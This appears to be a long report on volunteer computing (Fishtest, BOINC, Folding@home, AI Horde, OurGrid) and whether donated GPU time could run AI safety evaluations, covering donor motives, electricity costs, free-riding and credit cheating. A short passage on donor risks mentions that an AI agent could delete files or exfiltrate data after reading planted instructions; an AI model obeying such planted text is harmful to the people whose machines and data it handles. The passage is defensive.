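Fishtest reduces the number of games with a sequential test. As results arrive, the server calculates how much more likely they are if the change brings the hoped-for gain than if it brings none. The match stops once this ratio reaches about 19 to 1 in either direction. In the example, this halves the average number of games to about 80,000, and a clearly bad change fails much sooner. At half a minute per game, 80,000 games take one processor core 28 days and a thousand donated cores about 40 minutes.

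An evaluation of a language model could save work in the same way. If a researcher wants to know whether one system prompt makes a model refuse more often than another, the coordinator can stop sending out prompts once the answer is clear enough. The coordinator has to set the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look favorable is more likely to find a difference that isn't there.

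Fishtest also checks each machine for faults and unusual results. Before playing, the machine runs the program on a fixed list of positions and counts how many positions it searches. The count must match the developer's exactly, so this check catches a faulty build before it affects any games. The machine also measures its own speed, and slower machines get more time per game so that the programs do about the same amount of searching on every machine. During the match, the server compares each machine's wins, draws and losses with the overall pattern and counts crashes and games lost on time. It can then discard results from an unusual machine and have others replay the games. A donor who invented results close to the average would be harder to detect.

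Fishtest has lasted partly because it does not depend on one researcher for ideas. Programmers from around the world submit changes and get a clear result for each one, often within hours or days. The improved program is also free for the donors to use. An AI safety project could similarly let many researchers submit evaluations for a shared pool of donors to run. Somebody would still need to check that those evaluations were worth running and safe to send to strangers' computers.

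### Free computing from institutions

Safety researchers can also ask institutions for computing power. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, lists computing for researchers as part of its field-building work in its *Work overview*. As of 2024, its cluster had 256 Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Approved researchers use it for free.

Running day and night, the cluster's 256 A100s provide 6,144 card-hours a day. Matching that would take 768 donors, each lending an RTX 5090 for eight hours every night. The two cards generate text for a single prompt at similar speeds, because the A100 reads its memory at about 2 terabytes per second, only slightly faster than the RTX 5090. The cluster can also join several processors to run a model too large for any home computer, and the researcher doesn't have to worry that a stranger has returned a false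 answer.

AI companies give away access to their own models. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in credits for its API, the service through which programs send prompts to a model. At the January 2026 prices given earlier, $1,000 would pay for 25 runs of the 100-million-token evaluation on GPT-5 nano, but less than half of one run on Claude Opus 4.5. A donor's RTX 5060 Ti would take about 330 nights to complete 25 runs with Qwen3-8B.

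For a modest evaluation, then, one successful application for a grant or credits can replace most of a year of overnight computing from one donor. Volunteers are more useful to researchers whose applications are rejected, or whose studies need open-weight models at a scale that a small grant won't cover. Volunteer computing also suits work that should not depend on the goodwill of the company being studied, since a company that gives out credits can refuse to renew them.

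## Why do people donate computing time, and is it worth the electricity?

Free computing from an institution lasts as long as the grant, but volunteers can leave at any time. Darch and Carusi (2010), in *Retaining volunteers in volunteer computing projects*, report that by April 2010 nearly five in six people who had registered for BOINC projects no longer took part. A coordinator needs to know why people join and why a minority stay for years and buy extra hardware.

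### Why people join

Most donors say they want to help science. In a poll the BOINC project ran in 2006 and 2007, about three-quarters of respondents said they took part because the science was important and beneficial. Fewer than one in six chose fair, quick or generous credit as an important reason to continue.

Viola Krebs found something similar at MalariaControl.net, whose donors ran simulations of how malaria spreads. Between 693 and 1,097 people answered her questions, most of them computing professionals. *Patterns of Participation and Motivation in Folding@home* (Curtis, 2018) reports that her respondents put contributing to a community and supporting a cause at the top of a list of ten motives. Learning, networking and professional experience mattered less, though many wanted some reward, such as points.

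Curtis also surveyed 407 Folding@home donors, who described their reasons in their own words. Making a contribution came up 207 times and making full use of a computer 128 times. Another 74 people mentioned a disease the project studies, such as cancer or Alzheimer's, that had affected them or their family. Only 16 mentioned competition. The sample was 98 percent male, and 37 percent worked in IT. Curtis recruited through the project's forum and newsletter, so she probably reached the keener donors.

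This evidence all comes from medicine, climate science and astronomy. AI safety gives donors no personal motive comparable to having a parent with Alzheimer's, so a project would have to find people who already worry about AI or who like running language models.

### Why some people give much more

A donor's stated reason for taking part is a poor guide to how much they will give. Nov, Arazy and Anderson (2014), in *Scientists@Home*, surveyed a random sample of 4,954 recently active BOINC donors and got 1,202 usable replies. The donors rated the importance of several motives from 1 to 7 and said whether they intended to contribute more. In the table, a correlation of 0 means a motive and this intention are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

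| Motive | Average rating out of 7 | Correlation with intending to give more |
|---|---|---|
| The project's goals | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| Enjoyment | 5.5 | 0.41 |
| Approval of friends and family | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Reputation among other donors | 3.0 | 0.39 |

Donors rated reputation lowest among their motives, but it predicted their intention to increase their donations about as well as enjoyment did. They rated the project's goals highest, yet this rating was the weakest predictor. That is partly because nearly everyone gave the goals a 6 or 7, so the scores barely distinguish heavy donors from light ones. The goals may still be why people join.

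These are stated intentions, which people may not act on. In an earlier survey, the same researchers matched the answers of 274 SETI@home donors with records of their computers' work, and found that people who belonged to a team gave more. That doesn't prove that teams lead people to give more, since keen donors are also more likely to join one.

Donors may also understate how much they care about points. Few of Curtis's respondents mentioned competition, but when Folding@home changed how it awarded points, its forums filled with angry posts. Curtis compares this with Holohan and Garg's earlier study of SETI@home and the Mersenne prime search, in which respondents had "official" reasons about helping research and "unofficial" ones about beating other people.

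The heaviest donors are often hobbyists. Overclockers, who run computer chips above their rated speed, use Folding@home to test their machines and compete with each other. Some spend thousands of dollars on a machine. Curtis interviewed eight of them by email. One said he first wanted to build the fastest computer he could, then came to care more about the diseases the project studies as he learned about its work. So a project can recruit people through their hobby and interest them in the research later.

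### What keeps them

Darch and Carusi studied climateprediction.net, a climate-modelling project at Oxford whose work units took about four months each on a home computer. They collected 35 questionnaires from active donors and read many forum threads, including posts by former donors. In a separate random sample of 1,000 active donors, about a tenth were what they call Super-Crunchers, who ran several computers for many hours a day. This group had earned about 60 percent of all credit, and just 0.2 percent of donors had earned more than a tenth of it.

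Super-Crunchers stayed for the prestige. They announced milestones on the forums, and other donors congratulated them. These posts earned them prestige because people trusted the scores and many people read the posts.

About 80 percent of donors were members of the public with little other contact with science, and they earned less than a quarter of the credit. Many were offended by the suggestion that they did it for points, but some threatened to leave when their points stopped updating. Darch and Carusi explain that points mattered because a rising score showed donors that their computer was doing something and that the project was making progress. News of published results, or a display of how much of a work unit was finished, gave similar reassurance.

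A third group, the Alpha-Testers, tried out new software by invitation and had often signed up for 15 or more projects. They liked being among a chosen few and didn't mind if work arrived irregularly. Darch and Carusi recommend them to small projects and cite BRaTS@Home as an example, which ran on about 50 invited donors.

Inviting a few dozen people with good graphics cards seems the best model for a new AI safety project. MLC@Home let anyone join, then lost donors when it couldn't keep them supplied with work. A small group would be easier to keep busy and informed, but the project would suffer badly if two or three of the biggest donors left.

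### How fast help comes and goes

Public attention can bring in a huge number of donors, but it doesn't keep them. The million devices that Zimmerman and colleagues counted on Folding@home in 2020 joined when almost everyone had a reason to care about COVID-19. By October 2025, the project had at most about a hundredth of the computing power its website had reported at the peak. Graphics cards had become faster since then, so the number of machines had probably fallen even further.

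MalariaControl.net had the same trouble on a smaller scale. A presentation from CERN, the physics laboratory that hosted its development, reports that the project gained up to 2,000 new donors in a single day, but that only 10,000 of the 30,000 who had joined were still active.

Committed donors also switch between projects. In *Folding@Home January TeAm record run 2026*, a discussion among members of one team, a participant reports that the team earned 703 million points on 1 January. That was 40 percent of its total for the last week of December, when many members had lent their graphics cards to a prime-number project, and nearly three times its daily average for that week. Presumably the prime-number project lost the computing time that Folding@home gained.

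*Quantifying online citizen science* finds that participation in distributed computing has declined since its rapid growth in the early 2000s, while projects in which people record observations of nature have kept growing. The study covers more than 14 million accounts over two decades.

Tehhund's *Does the world want BOINC?* (2023), a MetaFilter thread, includes donors' explanations for the decline of volunteer computing. Several pointed out that home computers used to take minutes to start, so people left them on all day and a project could use power that would have been wasted anyway. A modern computer sleeps at a few watts and wakes almost at once. Other suggestions were that screensavers went out of fashion, that cryptocurrency attracted the same hobbyists, and that researchers can now rent cheap cloud computing. The thread doesn't establish which mattered most, but because computers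 now sleep when idle, donors mostly give electricity rather than spare capacity on a machine that would be running anyway.

### Would payment help?

If donors are paying for electricity, a project could offer to pay them. The usual worry is that payment reduces goodwill, an effect economists call crowding out. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000). They sent Israeli school students from door to door to collect for charity. Some students heard only a speech about the importance of the work, while others were also promised 1 percent or 10 percent of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own funds. The unpaid students collected the most. Those promised 1 percent collected about a third less, and those promised 10 percent collected more than the 1 percent group but less than the unpaid group. The small payments seem to have made students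 treat collecting as a badly paid job instead of a good deed.

The same economists also studied day-care centres that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A project that tries paying its donors may therefore be unable to return to relying on unpaid volunteers.

Research on blood donation suggests that rewards can increase giving. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards such as gift cards and found that nearly all of them increased donations. In their own study of American blood drives, however, a good part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have given at a drive nearby. BOINC donors can switch projects even more easily, so a reward might mostly move them between projects.

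Recognition looks like a safer incentive than cash. Nov and colleagues surveyed three projects and found that, in each, donors who cared more about their reputation also tended to enjoy taking part more. They call this "crowding in", but their evidence is a correlation from a questionnaire, which is weaker than an experiment, and it concerns status, not money.

The sums on offer are also small. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) describes BeeNet, an early market for language-model output from privately owned graphics cards. BeeNet pays owners $0.056 per million tokens, or $5.60 for the 100-million-token evaluation in the earlier example. That may not cover the electricity, as the next calculations show, and small payments did worst in the door-to-door experiment.

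Gridcoin has rewarded BOINC work with cryptocurrency since 2013. BOINC still lost about 85 percent of its active participants between 2018 and 2026, although the fall might have been worse without the reward. The coins also created a motive for theft, and in *Breaking and Fixing Gridcoin* (2017), Martin Grothe and colleagues showed that an attacker could claim coins that another donor's work had earned. They helped the developers fix the flaw.

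Some SETI@home donors faked work for a place on a leader board, so Lin and Zhang go too far when they argue that volunteers have no motive to cheat because nobody pays them. Cash would add another motive, and most of Curtis's respondents wanted no extra reward anyway. Among the quarter who did, the most popular idea was a tax deduction for their electricity, suggested by 31 people. About 20 wanted more acknowledgement in scientific papers, which a safety project could offer for free.

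### Should donors give money instead?

The essayist Gwern argues in *Charity is not about Helping* that people who run Folding@home would do more good by switching it off and donating the money they save on electricity. Using figures from 2010 and 2011, he estimated that the project drew 15 megawatts, which cost its volunteers $12.65 million a year at the average American electricity price. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated at the time that saving a life cost under $1,000, so the same money could have saved more than 12,000 people a year. Gwern also estimated that air pollution from the power stations supplying the project killed about one person a year.

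Against this, Gwern found 75 papers in about a decade, none of which seemed important to him, and no life saved. He admits that he is not a biologist. To the reply that a breakthrough might still come, he answers with a formula. Suppose that a project will run for *n* years, that it has a probability *p* of ever making a great discovery, and that the discovery is equally likely in any year. After *x* years without one, the probability that it will still come is

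p(1 − x/n) / (1 − px/n).

With a generous starting probability of 90 percent and 11 years of a 20-year project gone, the formula gives 80 percent. Gwern notes that this modest drop would be far larger if one expected most discoveries around the middle of the project's life. The formula only helps if one can say what counts as a great discovery and how likely it was at the start, which is what his critics dispute.

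A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the calculation for the 2020 peak and estimated a power draw of 508 megawatts. The electricity would cost $603 million a year, enough to save 262,163 lives at $2,300 each. These figures are much too high. The calculation uses 100 watts for each of 4.8 million processor cores, but that is roughly the power used by a whole computer, which has several cores. At four cores per computer, the processors would need 120 megawatts instead of 480. The calculation also assumes that the peak lasted all year, but many of the donors soon left.

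Gwern's basic comparison still holds after these corrections, because hardly any use of money looks good beside the cheapest ways to save a life. But it assumes that donors would otherwise give the money away. He counted about 300,000 volunteers, so his total is about $42 a year each, spread over their electricity bills. An overclocker who would run the machine hard anyway may just run another benchmark instead. When orenmn asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether running Folding@home was worthwhile, one commenter wondered whether its real achievement was to get electricity from people who would never have given cash. Another advised against worrying about $10 a year either way.

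One would-be donor followed half of Gwern's advice. In *Where should I give spare computing power, as an aspiring rationalist/altruist?*, 1point7point4 (2020) asked the LessWrong forum for suggestions. Ten months later, they returned to say that they now planned to do nothing, citing Gwern's title and the electricity, though MLC@Home looked promising. The post doesn't mention giving money instead. This is a single case, but it shows how the argument can lead someone to decide against donating computing time without donating anything else.

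A donor who specifically wants to support AI safety research only has to ask whether the project could buy the same tokens for less than the donor spends generating them. This is easier than comparing the value of an evaluation with that of malaria nets.

### The bill for 100 million tokens

At 100 tokens per second, the example evaluation takes 278 hours. Lin and Zhang assume a graphics card that draws 350 watts, which would use about 97 kilowatt-hours in that time. They price electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, which is low for a household; one donor in the MetaFilter thread mentions $0.44 in California. The table also uses Lin and Zhang's two faster speeds, which a card can reach by batching.

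| Tokens per second | Kilowatt-hours | Cost at $0.08 | Cost at $0.44 | Run three times at $0.08 | Run three times at $0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | $7.78 | $42.78 | $23.33 | $128.33 |
| 400 | 24 | $1.94 | $10.69 | $5.83 | $32.08 |
| 1,600 | 6 | $0.49 | $2.67 | $1.46 | $8.02 |

BeeNet charges $8 for 100 million output tokens. The same number from GPT-5 nano, a small closed model, cost $40 in January 2026. A Californian who runs one prompt at a time would spend $43 on electricity to produce what the project could buy for $8. If the coordinator sends every work unit to three such donors, they would spend $128 in total. In that case Gwern is right, and each donor should send the project $8 instead of donating computing time.

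With batching, donated computing becomes worth the electricity. At 1,600 tokens per second and the low electricity price, 49 cents of power produces tokens that would cost $8 to buy. Even three runs at the Californian price cost about as much as buying the tokens once. The number of prompts run together matters more than where the donor lives, because it changes the bill by a factor of 16, while the electricity price changes it by a factor of less than 6.

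The real bill will usually be somewhat higher. An RTX 5090 is rated at 575 watts, and the rest of the computer adds to the bill if it would otherwise be asleep. At the fastest speed LMSYS measured for Muse Glimmer, the card would finish the job in 19 hours and use 11 kilowatt-hours at full power. That costs $0.88 or $4.84, depending on the electricity price, which is still less than BeeNet's price. Small or old cards that can't hold a large batch do worse.

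Buying tokens doesn't remove the need for checks, either. Lin and Zhang cite documented cases of paid services misrepresenting which model they were running, so a careful researcher might buy some answers twice. But even three purchases from BeeNet would cost $24, less than one unbatched run in California.

For a single evaluation of this size, each of these sums is less than the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. They begin to matter for a job a hundred times larger, where the tokens would cost $800 from BeeNet and the electricity for one run would cost from $49 to $4,278. A coordinator at that scale should measure each donor's speed and power use, and tell those with slow cards or expensive electricity that giving a few dollars would help more than giving computing time. Money can also buy access to closed models.

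### What else donors risk

Donors also put their hardware at risk. In the MetaFilter thread, one donor remembers a processor that overheated until it began to crash, and a laptop whose fan failed after months at full speed. Desktop computers with good cooling cope better, and a coordinator could turn laptops away. Another donor admits to installing SETI@home on work computers where it shouldn't have been. This could cause trouble with an employer, and it means someone else pays for the electricity without having agreed to.

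Running a stranger's program is a more serious risk. Darch and Carusi list it among the issues to settle before starting a project, because donors must be able to trust that their private data are safe and that the software won't open their computers to attack. BOINC's digital signatures verify that a program came from the project, but not that the project is honest or competent.

AI agents make this harder. In a project like autoresearch@home, an agent writes new code on the donor's own machine and runs it before anyone has read or signed it. The agent might delete files or send data elsewhere by mistake, or because somebody planted instructions in text it read. A container without internet access prevents most of this. For donors who have a spare computer, running the agent there and keeping nothing private on it is safer still.

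The harmful text that refusal tests can leave on a donor's disk may also be illegal to keep. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. Academic research can be an excuse, but it is unclear how far that would protect a donor who isn't a researcher and never saw the prompts. Other countries have different rules, and a coordinator with donors in thirty countries can't check them all.

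The coordinator can reduce the danger by having the client hold answers in memory and delete them after uploading them, though a curious donor could still save a copy. The coordinator should also describe each kind of test in plain words before donors sign up, and let them choose which kinds to accept. Any test whose answers would be illegal for an ordinary person to keep should run on the researchers' own machines.

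## Who free-rides when nobody is paid?

Donors pay for the electricity and accept these risks, while anyone can use the results for free. Economists call it free-riding when someone benefits from a shared effort without contributing to it. In shared computing, people use the term for three things: benefiting from published research without having helped, using a pool of shared machines without adding any, and taking credit for work one didn't do.

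Reading a published evaluation without donating does no harm, because it uses none of the donors' computing and researchers publish so that non-donors can use the results. People who sign up to donate and then lose interest are just as harmless, since they only take up a row in the project's database.

Free riding can be a problem in pools where members run their own jobs, because an hour of computing that goes to one member isn't available to another. *SwarmHarness* (Jose, 2026), a proposal for a network where people earn and spend computing credits, gives the example of Petals, which splits a large language model among volunteers' graphics cards. Anyone can use Petals without lending a card. BOINC is a donation project whose donors don't submit their own jobs, so newcomers who lend no computing time don't use any either. Jose's argument that free riders threaten BOINC as it grows therefore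 confuses a donation project with a pool.

*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes how participants can take credit for work they never did when several parties train a model together. A participant that wants the finished model without doing any training can send back the model it received, perhaps with a little random noise to make it look like new work. More subtly, it can subtract one round's model from the next and submit the difference as its own contribution. Volunteer computing has also had false claims of credit, as SETI@home's leader board showed, and a coordinator can only stop them by checking the work.

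### Why anyone gives at all

Economists use a simple model to explain why people may not contribute to something that would benefit them all. Each of *n* people starts with an amount *e* and chooses how much of it to give. Each dollar given is worth *a* dollars to every person in the group, including those who gave nothing. If person *i* gives *cᵢ*, they end up with

payoff = e − cᵢ + a(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ).

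If *a* is less than 1 and *na* is more than 1, each dollar given returns less than a dollar to the giver but more than a dollar to the group as a whole. A selfish person then gives nothing, even though everyone would be better off if everyone gave.

Suppose 100 people could each spend $10 on electricity for a safety project, and each dollar of electricity produces research worth 5 cents to each of them, or $5 in total. The table shows the outcome for one of them.

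| What the other 99 do | This person gives $10 | This person gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All give $10 | $50.00 | $59.50 |
| All give nothing | $0.50 | $10.00 |

Giving leaves this person $9.50 worse off whatever the others do. If all 100 reason this way, each keeps $10, when each would have had $50 if everyone had given.

The model therefore predicts that volunteer computing shouldn't exist. Around 1990, the economist James Andreoni proposed that people give anyway because they get some satisfaction from the act of giving, apart from what the gift achieves. He called this warm glow. If each dollar given brings the giver satisfaction worth *w* dollars, the payoff gains a term, *wcᵢ*, and giving is worthwhile when *a* + *w* is more than 1. In the example, *w* has to be more than 0.95. In a real project, *a* is close to zero because one more night of computing hardly changes any donor's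 life, so almost all of the motive has to come from *w*.

Warm glow also changes how donors react to what others give. Someone who only wants the research done can stop contributing once a grant or another donor supports it, but someone who enjoys giving would lose that enjoyment by stopping, so they have less reason to cut back. For the same reason, they needn't care how many others give nothing. The survey by Nov and colleagues is consistent with this, since enjoyment predicted donors' intention to give more much better than the project's goals did. But some of that enjoyment probably comes from tinkering with computers, which isn't quite what Andreoni meant by warm glow.

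So people who read the research without contributing affect a donation project only if they make donating less satisfying, and there is little sign that they do. The donors in the last two sections complained about points that stopped updating, work that ran out and results that nobody analysed, not about readers who hadn't contributed.

Donors might mind free-riding more in AI safety than in other fields, because the company that built the model gets free testing. A donor who doesn't mind strangers benefiting from malaria research might still object to paying for the electricity used to test a rich company's model. A project can make this objection less likely by choosing questions that the company is unlikely to study or publish itself, and by explaining that choice to donors.

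### What happened on Gnutella

Gnutella, a file-sharing network that appeared in 2000, is the best-known case of free-riding on a shared pool. Its users could download files directly from one another's computers without sharing any themselves. In August 2000, Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman monitored the network for 24 hours and counted the files shared by 33,335 computers. About 66 percent of the computers shared nothing. The top 1 percent shared 37 percent of the files, and the top 20 percent shared 98 percent.

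Even the computers that shared files were often of little use. In a separate sample of about 11,600 of them, 63 percent never answered a search request, presumably because they had nothing anyone was looking for. Adar and Huberman couldn't see who downloaded what, so some users they counted as free riders may have taken very little.

Contributions to volunteer computing are also very uneven. A tenth of climateprediction.net's donors earned about 60 percent of its credit. But a donor who does little for a climate model doesn't slow anyone else down. On Gnutella, each computer could serve only a limited number of downloads at once, so if a few computers held most of the files people wanted, they would soon be too busy to serve everyone. Adar and Huberman warned that the network might collapse.

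Two later studies disagree about how common free-riding on Gnutella was. Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine (2005), in *Free riding on Gnutella revisited*, reported that the network's performance was getting worse. Other researchers usually quote their figure as 85 percent of users sharing nothing. Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie (2005), in *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network*, found that only 15 percent shared nothing, and suggested that more people were sharing because they had faster home connections and the software's makers encouraged it.

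Much of this gap could come from the method. Zhao and colleagues found about 2.2 million computers on the network on 13 June 2005 but reached only 410,512 of them, or 19 percent. Many of the others were behind firewalls or had gone offline. The true figure could have been anywhere from about 3 percent, if all the unreached computers shared something, to about 84 percent, if none of them did. The 15 percent is therefore reliable only if the unreached computers were similar to the ones they reached.

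Gnutella grew even with many free-riders. Zhao and colleagues report that its number of simultaneous users had tripled in a year, to around two million. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* uses economic models to reach a similar conclusion, that such networks can work well despite a lot of free-riding. File sharing has an advantage over computing here, because a downloaded song is a new copy that its owner can pass on, while an hour on a graphics card can be used only once.

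### BitTorrent's tit-for-tat

Pools can discourage free-riding through reciprocity, serving members who contribute before those who don't. BitTorrent, a later file-sharing system, does this with a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of treating others as they have just treated you. *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent* (Cohen, 2003) explains how it works.

The publisher cuts a file into pieces, typically a quarter of a megabyte each, and everyone who wants the file downloads different pieces and trades them. Each user's program normally uploads to four others at a time. Every ten seconds, it checks which users have sent it data fastest on average over about the last 20 seconds, and uploads to them for the next ten. Anyone who sends nothing soon drops out of the four.

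This rule alone would shut out newcomers, who have nothing to send yet. So the program always uploads to one user on trial, regardless of what it gets back, and picks a different one every 30 seconds. That is long enough for the user to start sending data in return and earn a regular place. An earlier version used long-term totals instead of recent speeds, but Cohen found that it performed poorly because the value of a connection changes quickly.

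Later researchers doubted that this system rewards generosity. *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (Piatek, Isdal and colleagues) examined whether selfish users could get around it. *BitTorrent is an Auction* (Levin, LaCurts and colleagues) cites evidence that users can gain by departing from the rules, and argues that BitTorrent works more like an auction than like tit-for-tat. A user needs to send only enough data to outbid the others for a place on the list, and gains nothing by sending more.

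Tit-for-tat also requires both sides to want something from each other at the same time. This is normal when thousands of people are downloading the same film. But a researcher who needs to run an evaluation tonight may have nothing to offer tonight's donors for several months. A computing pool therefore needs to track contributions over a longer period.

### OurGrid's Network of Favors

OurGrid, a system for sharing computers among research labs, keeps such a record without central accounting. A lab lends its machines when they are idle and borrows other labs' machines when it has a large job made up of independent tasks. *Discouraging Free Riding in a Peer-to-Peer CPU-Sharing Grid*, by Andrade, Brasileiro and colleagues, describes the rule for deciding who may borrow, called the Network of Favors.

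Each lab records how much computing it has given to and received from every other lab it has dealt with, and uses these records to score them. When two labs ask for the same idle machine, the owner lends it to the one with the higher score. Lab A's score for lab B could simply be the amount B has given A minus the amount B has received from A. Each lab uses only its own records, so nobody can distort the scores by lying about what happened between other labs.

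But simple subtraction rewards members for changing their names. Suppose that B has given A 10 hours and taken 12, while C has given nothing and taken 20. B's score is −2 and C's is −20, so B rightly comes first. But C can leave and rejoin as a newcomer with a score of 0, which puts it ahead of B. Andrade and colleagues prevent this by never letting a score fall below zero:

score = max(0, received from B − given to B).

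B and C now both score 0, and C gains nothing from a new name. But A can no longer tell B, which has helped, from C, which never has. So Andrade and colleagues add a small bonus for past help, such as the square root of the hours received.

| How A calculates the score | B | C | C under a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours received minus hours given | −2 | −20 | 0 |
| The same, but never below zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
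| With the square-root bonus, never below zero | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The square root grows slowly, so newcomers can still catch up with a lab that has a long history. They can also borrow a machine whenever no one with a higher score wants it. The rule only decides who comes first, so it never leaves a machine idle while someone wants it.

Andrade and colleagues also work out when it pays to contribute. Let *f* be the fraction of members who are free riders, *ε* the chance that a lent machine goes to one of them, and *v* the cost of lending as a fraction of what the borrower gains. When a machine is lent, the contributors as a group gain 1 − *ε* − *v* on average and the free riders gain *ε*. Dividing each gain by the size of the group shows that the average contributor does better when

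ε < (1 − v)f.

If lenders give up almost nothing, contributing is better than free riding only when free riders get a smaller share of the lent machines than their share of the membership. If half the members are free riders and a lender gives up a tenth of what the borrower gains, free riders must get less than 45 percent of the lent machines.

Andrade and colleagues tested whether the rule achieves this by simulating pools of 100 members. When free riders took a new name every turn and labs used simple subtraction, the free riders got about as much as if the labs had chosen borrowers at random. With any of the scores that never fall below zero, *ε* stayed below a third of *f* after the first 100 turns. Members then do better by contributing, unless a lender gives up more than two-thirds of what the borrower gains.

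The simulations assumed that every lab knew exactly how much real work it had received. In practice, a lab has to check for false results and measure the work fairly. If labs counted hours, a member could run several of another lab's tasks at once on one processor, so that each took longer and looked like a bigger favour. *Labs of the World, Unite!!!* (Cirne, Brasileiro and colleagues, 2006) describes OurGrid's solution, which is to compare the borrowed machine with the borrower's own. If tasks that take 10 minutes on the borrower's machine take 20 on the lender's, each 20 minutes there counts as 10.

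OurGrid began regular operation in December 2004, and by 2006 it had about a dozen labs and a few hundred machines. This showed that the software worked, but a dozen research labs are a weak test of how strangers behave.

### AI Horde's kudos

AI Horde applies reciprocity to AI models. Volunteers earn points called kudos for lending their graphics cards to generate images and text for anyone who asks. AI Horde's *Kudos* sets out the rules.

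The server gives each job a value in kudos and awards that amount to the volunteer whose machine completes it. Volunteers also earn a little for every ten minutes their machine is available, even if no work arrives. Requests from users with more kudos start nearer the front of the queue. Registered users have at least 25 kudos, which puts them slightly ahead of anonymous users, who have none. Users with no kudos can still make ordinary requests, but some demanding jobs require enough kudos to cover them. If the volunteers are too busy, a request eventually times out.

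Kudos never expire, so a volunteer can save them up. Someone with one modest graphics card can run it for weeks, then use the kudos to get 50 images at once from many machines, or to use a model too large for their own card. Users may give kudos away but not buy or sell them, although people who donate money to AI Horde receive some as thanks. The developers offset those with kudos that their own machines have earned.

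Many volunteers don't seem to be lending their graphics cards to get something back. AI Horde reports that most kudos go unspent and that anonymous users make most of the requests it completes. Most of the people it serves are therefore free riders by Gnutella's standard, but the service keeps running because many volunteers are content to give. Kudos mainly determine who waits when the machines are busy.

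AI Horde was still a small pool in July 2023, when its founder reported that nearly 100 volunteer machines were making images (dbzer0, 2023, *State of the AI Horde*). Running the service was already close to a full-time job for the founder. Haidra, a volunteer-run non-profit, now operates AI Horde with public donations and funding from NLnet, a Dutch foundation that supports open internet technology. So a pool that repays its volunteers with faster service still needs money and someone to maintain the server.

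### Would reciprocity suit safety researchers?

A reciprocal pool makes the most sense for small research groups that own a few graphics cards. Cirne and colleagues point out that a volunteer project needs publicity, a prominent topic and staff to run it, which most labs don't have. But researchers tend to alternate between running experiments and studying the results, and their machines are mostly idle while they think.

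Pooling can save a lot of waiting, though it doesn't add computing power. The 100-million-token evaluation in the earlier example takes one card 35 nights. If 35 researchers with similar cards form a pool, each can finish such an evaluation in one night and lend their card to the others for the remaining 34. Members would also know what they were running and why, so they might accept tests that a coordinator couldn't reasonably send to the public.

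This works best if the members need the machines at different times. AI researchers often work towards the same conference deadlines, so many of them would want the pool in the same week and leave it idle the week after. Checking also reduces what each member gets back. If the pool runs every work unit three times because its members don't trust one another, a researcher has to lend 105 nights of computing to get an evaluation that their own card could have finished in 35. Colleagues who trust one another could run far fewer repeats.

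The Network of Favors also has a problem when members seldom need help. A lab earns priority only with the labs it has helped, and members in the simulations had many chances to deal with each other again. A researcher who runs one big evaluation a year may find that the people who owe them favours have no machines free that week. A single balance that counts with every member, like AI Horde's, would suit such a researcher better, but somebody has to run the central server.

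A more basic objection is that the researchers who most need computing seldom have any to lend. A reciprocal pool ranks people by what they have lent, not by the merit of their research, so a student with a good idea and an old laptop would stay behind every member who owns a graphics card. It is unclear how many safety researchers own suitable cards that sit idle, but those who do are probably not the ones whose work is held up by a lack of computing.

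Members of the public have the opposite problem. They have graphics cards but no evaluations to run, so they would build up priority that they never use. One solution is to let them give it to a researcher, as AI Horde's rules allow. A safety group could ask its supporters to lend their cards to AI Horde and pass on the priority they earn, which AI Horde calls kudos. But a supporter's card might then generate images for strangers all night to move the researcher up a queue. The researcher also might not find the exact model version they need, because each volunteer on AI Horde chooses which models to load.

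It is simpler for the coordinator to send the evaluation straight to the supporters' machines. Someone still has to decide whose evaluation runs first, but they can judge the proposals on merit rather than by how much computing each researcher has lent. Reciprocity seems worth the trouble mainly for a few dozen researchers who already own graphics cards and know one another. They could start with a shared calendar and add a scoring rule if someone takes more than their share.

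## How are contributions counted and balanced?

A pool that ranks members by how much computing they have lent needs a fair way to measure it, as does a project that only wants to thank its donors. Counting hours gives slow computers too much credit, while counting work units favors donors who happen to get short ones. Volunteer projects have tried several other rules, and donors have found ways to exploit most of them.

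### BOINC's credit

At first, each donor's computer worked out its own claim. The BOINC client ran two short speed tests, Whetstone for decimal arithmetic and Dhrystone for whole numbers. A reply to Wilson, in *how claimed credit determined*, gives the formula:

claimed credit = (Whetstone + Dhrystone) × processor seconds / 1,728,000.

A computer that scored one billion operations per second on each test claimed 100 credits for a full day. Claims for the same work unit could differ widely. On Einstein@Home, Wilson's computers usually claimed about 50 credits where others claimed about 100. He still received about 100 because the project granted the middle claim.

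This rule based credit on time and reported speed. A donor who installed a faster version of the research program finished sooner and therefore claimed less credit, so some donors used an altered client that raised their claims. A computer that reported an impossible speed could also earn far too much credit. In August 2006, an administrator of Rosetta@home, a protein-structure project, removed a computer whose reported speed looked about a thousand times too high. Its owner then registered another that was earning about 8,000 credits per work unit. In the same forum thread, *What happened with the credits here?*, started by groundhog (2006), another donor reported getting 54 credits for almost eight hours' work. The administrator deleted the account of the donor with the suspect computers but couldn't tell whether that donor had meant to cheat.

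BOINC credit is now meant to estimate how much arithmetic a computer has done. Anderson defines one credit as a day's work by a reference machine that performs a billion operations per second on the Whetstone test. *BOINC Credit System*, a copy of Wikipedia's article, gives 200 credits for the same day's work. The difference in scale doesn't affect contributors' rankings.

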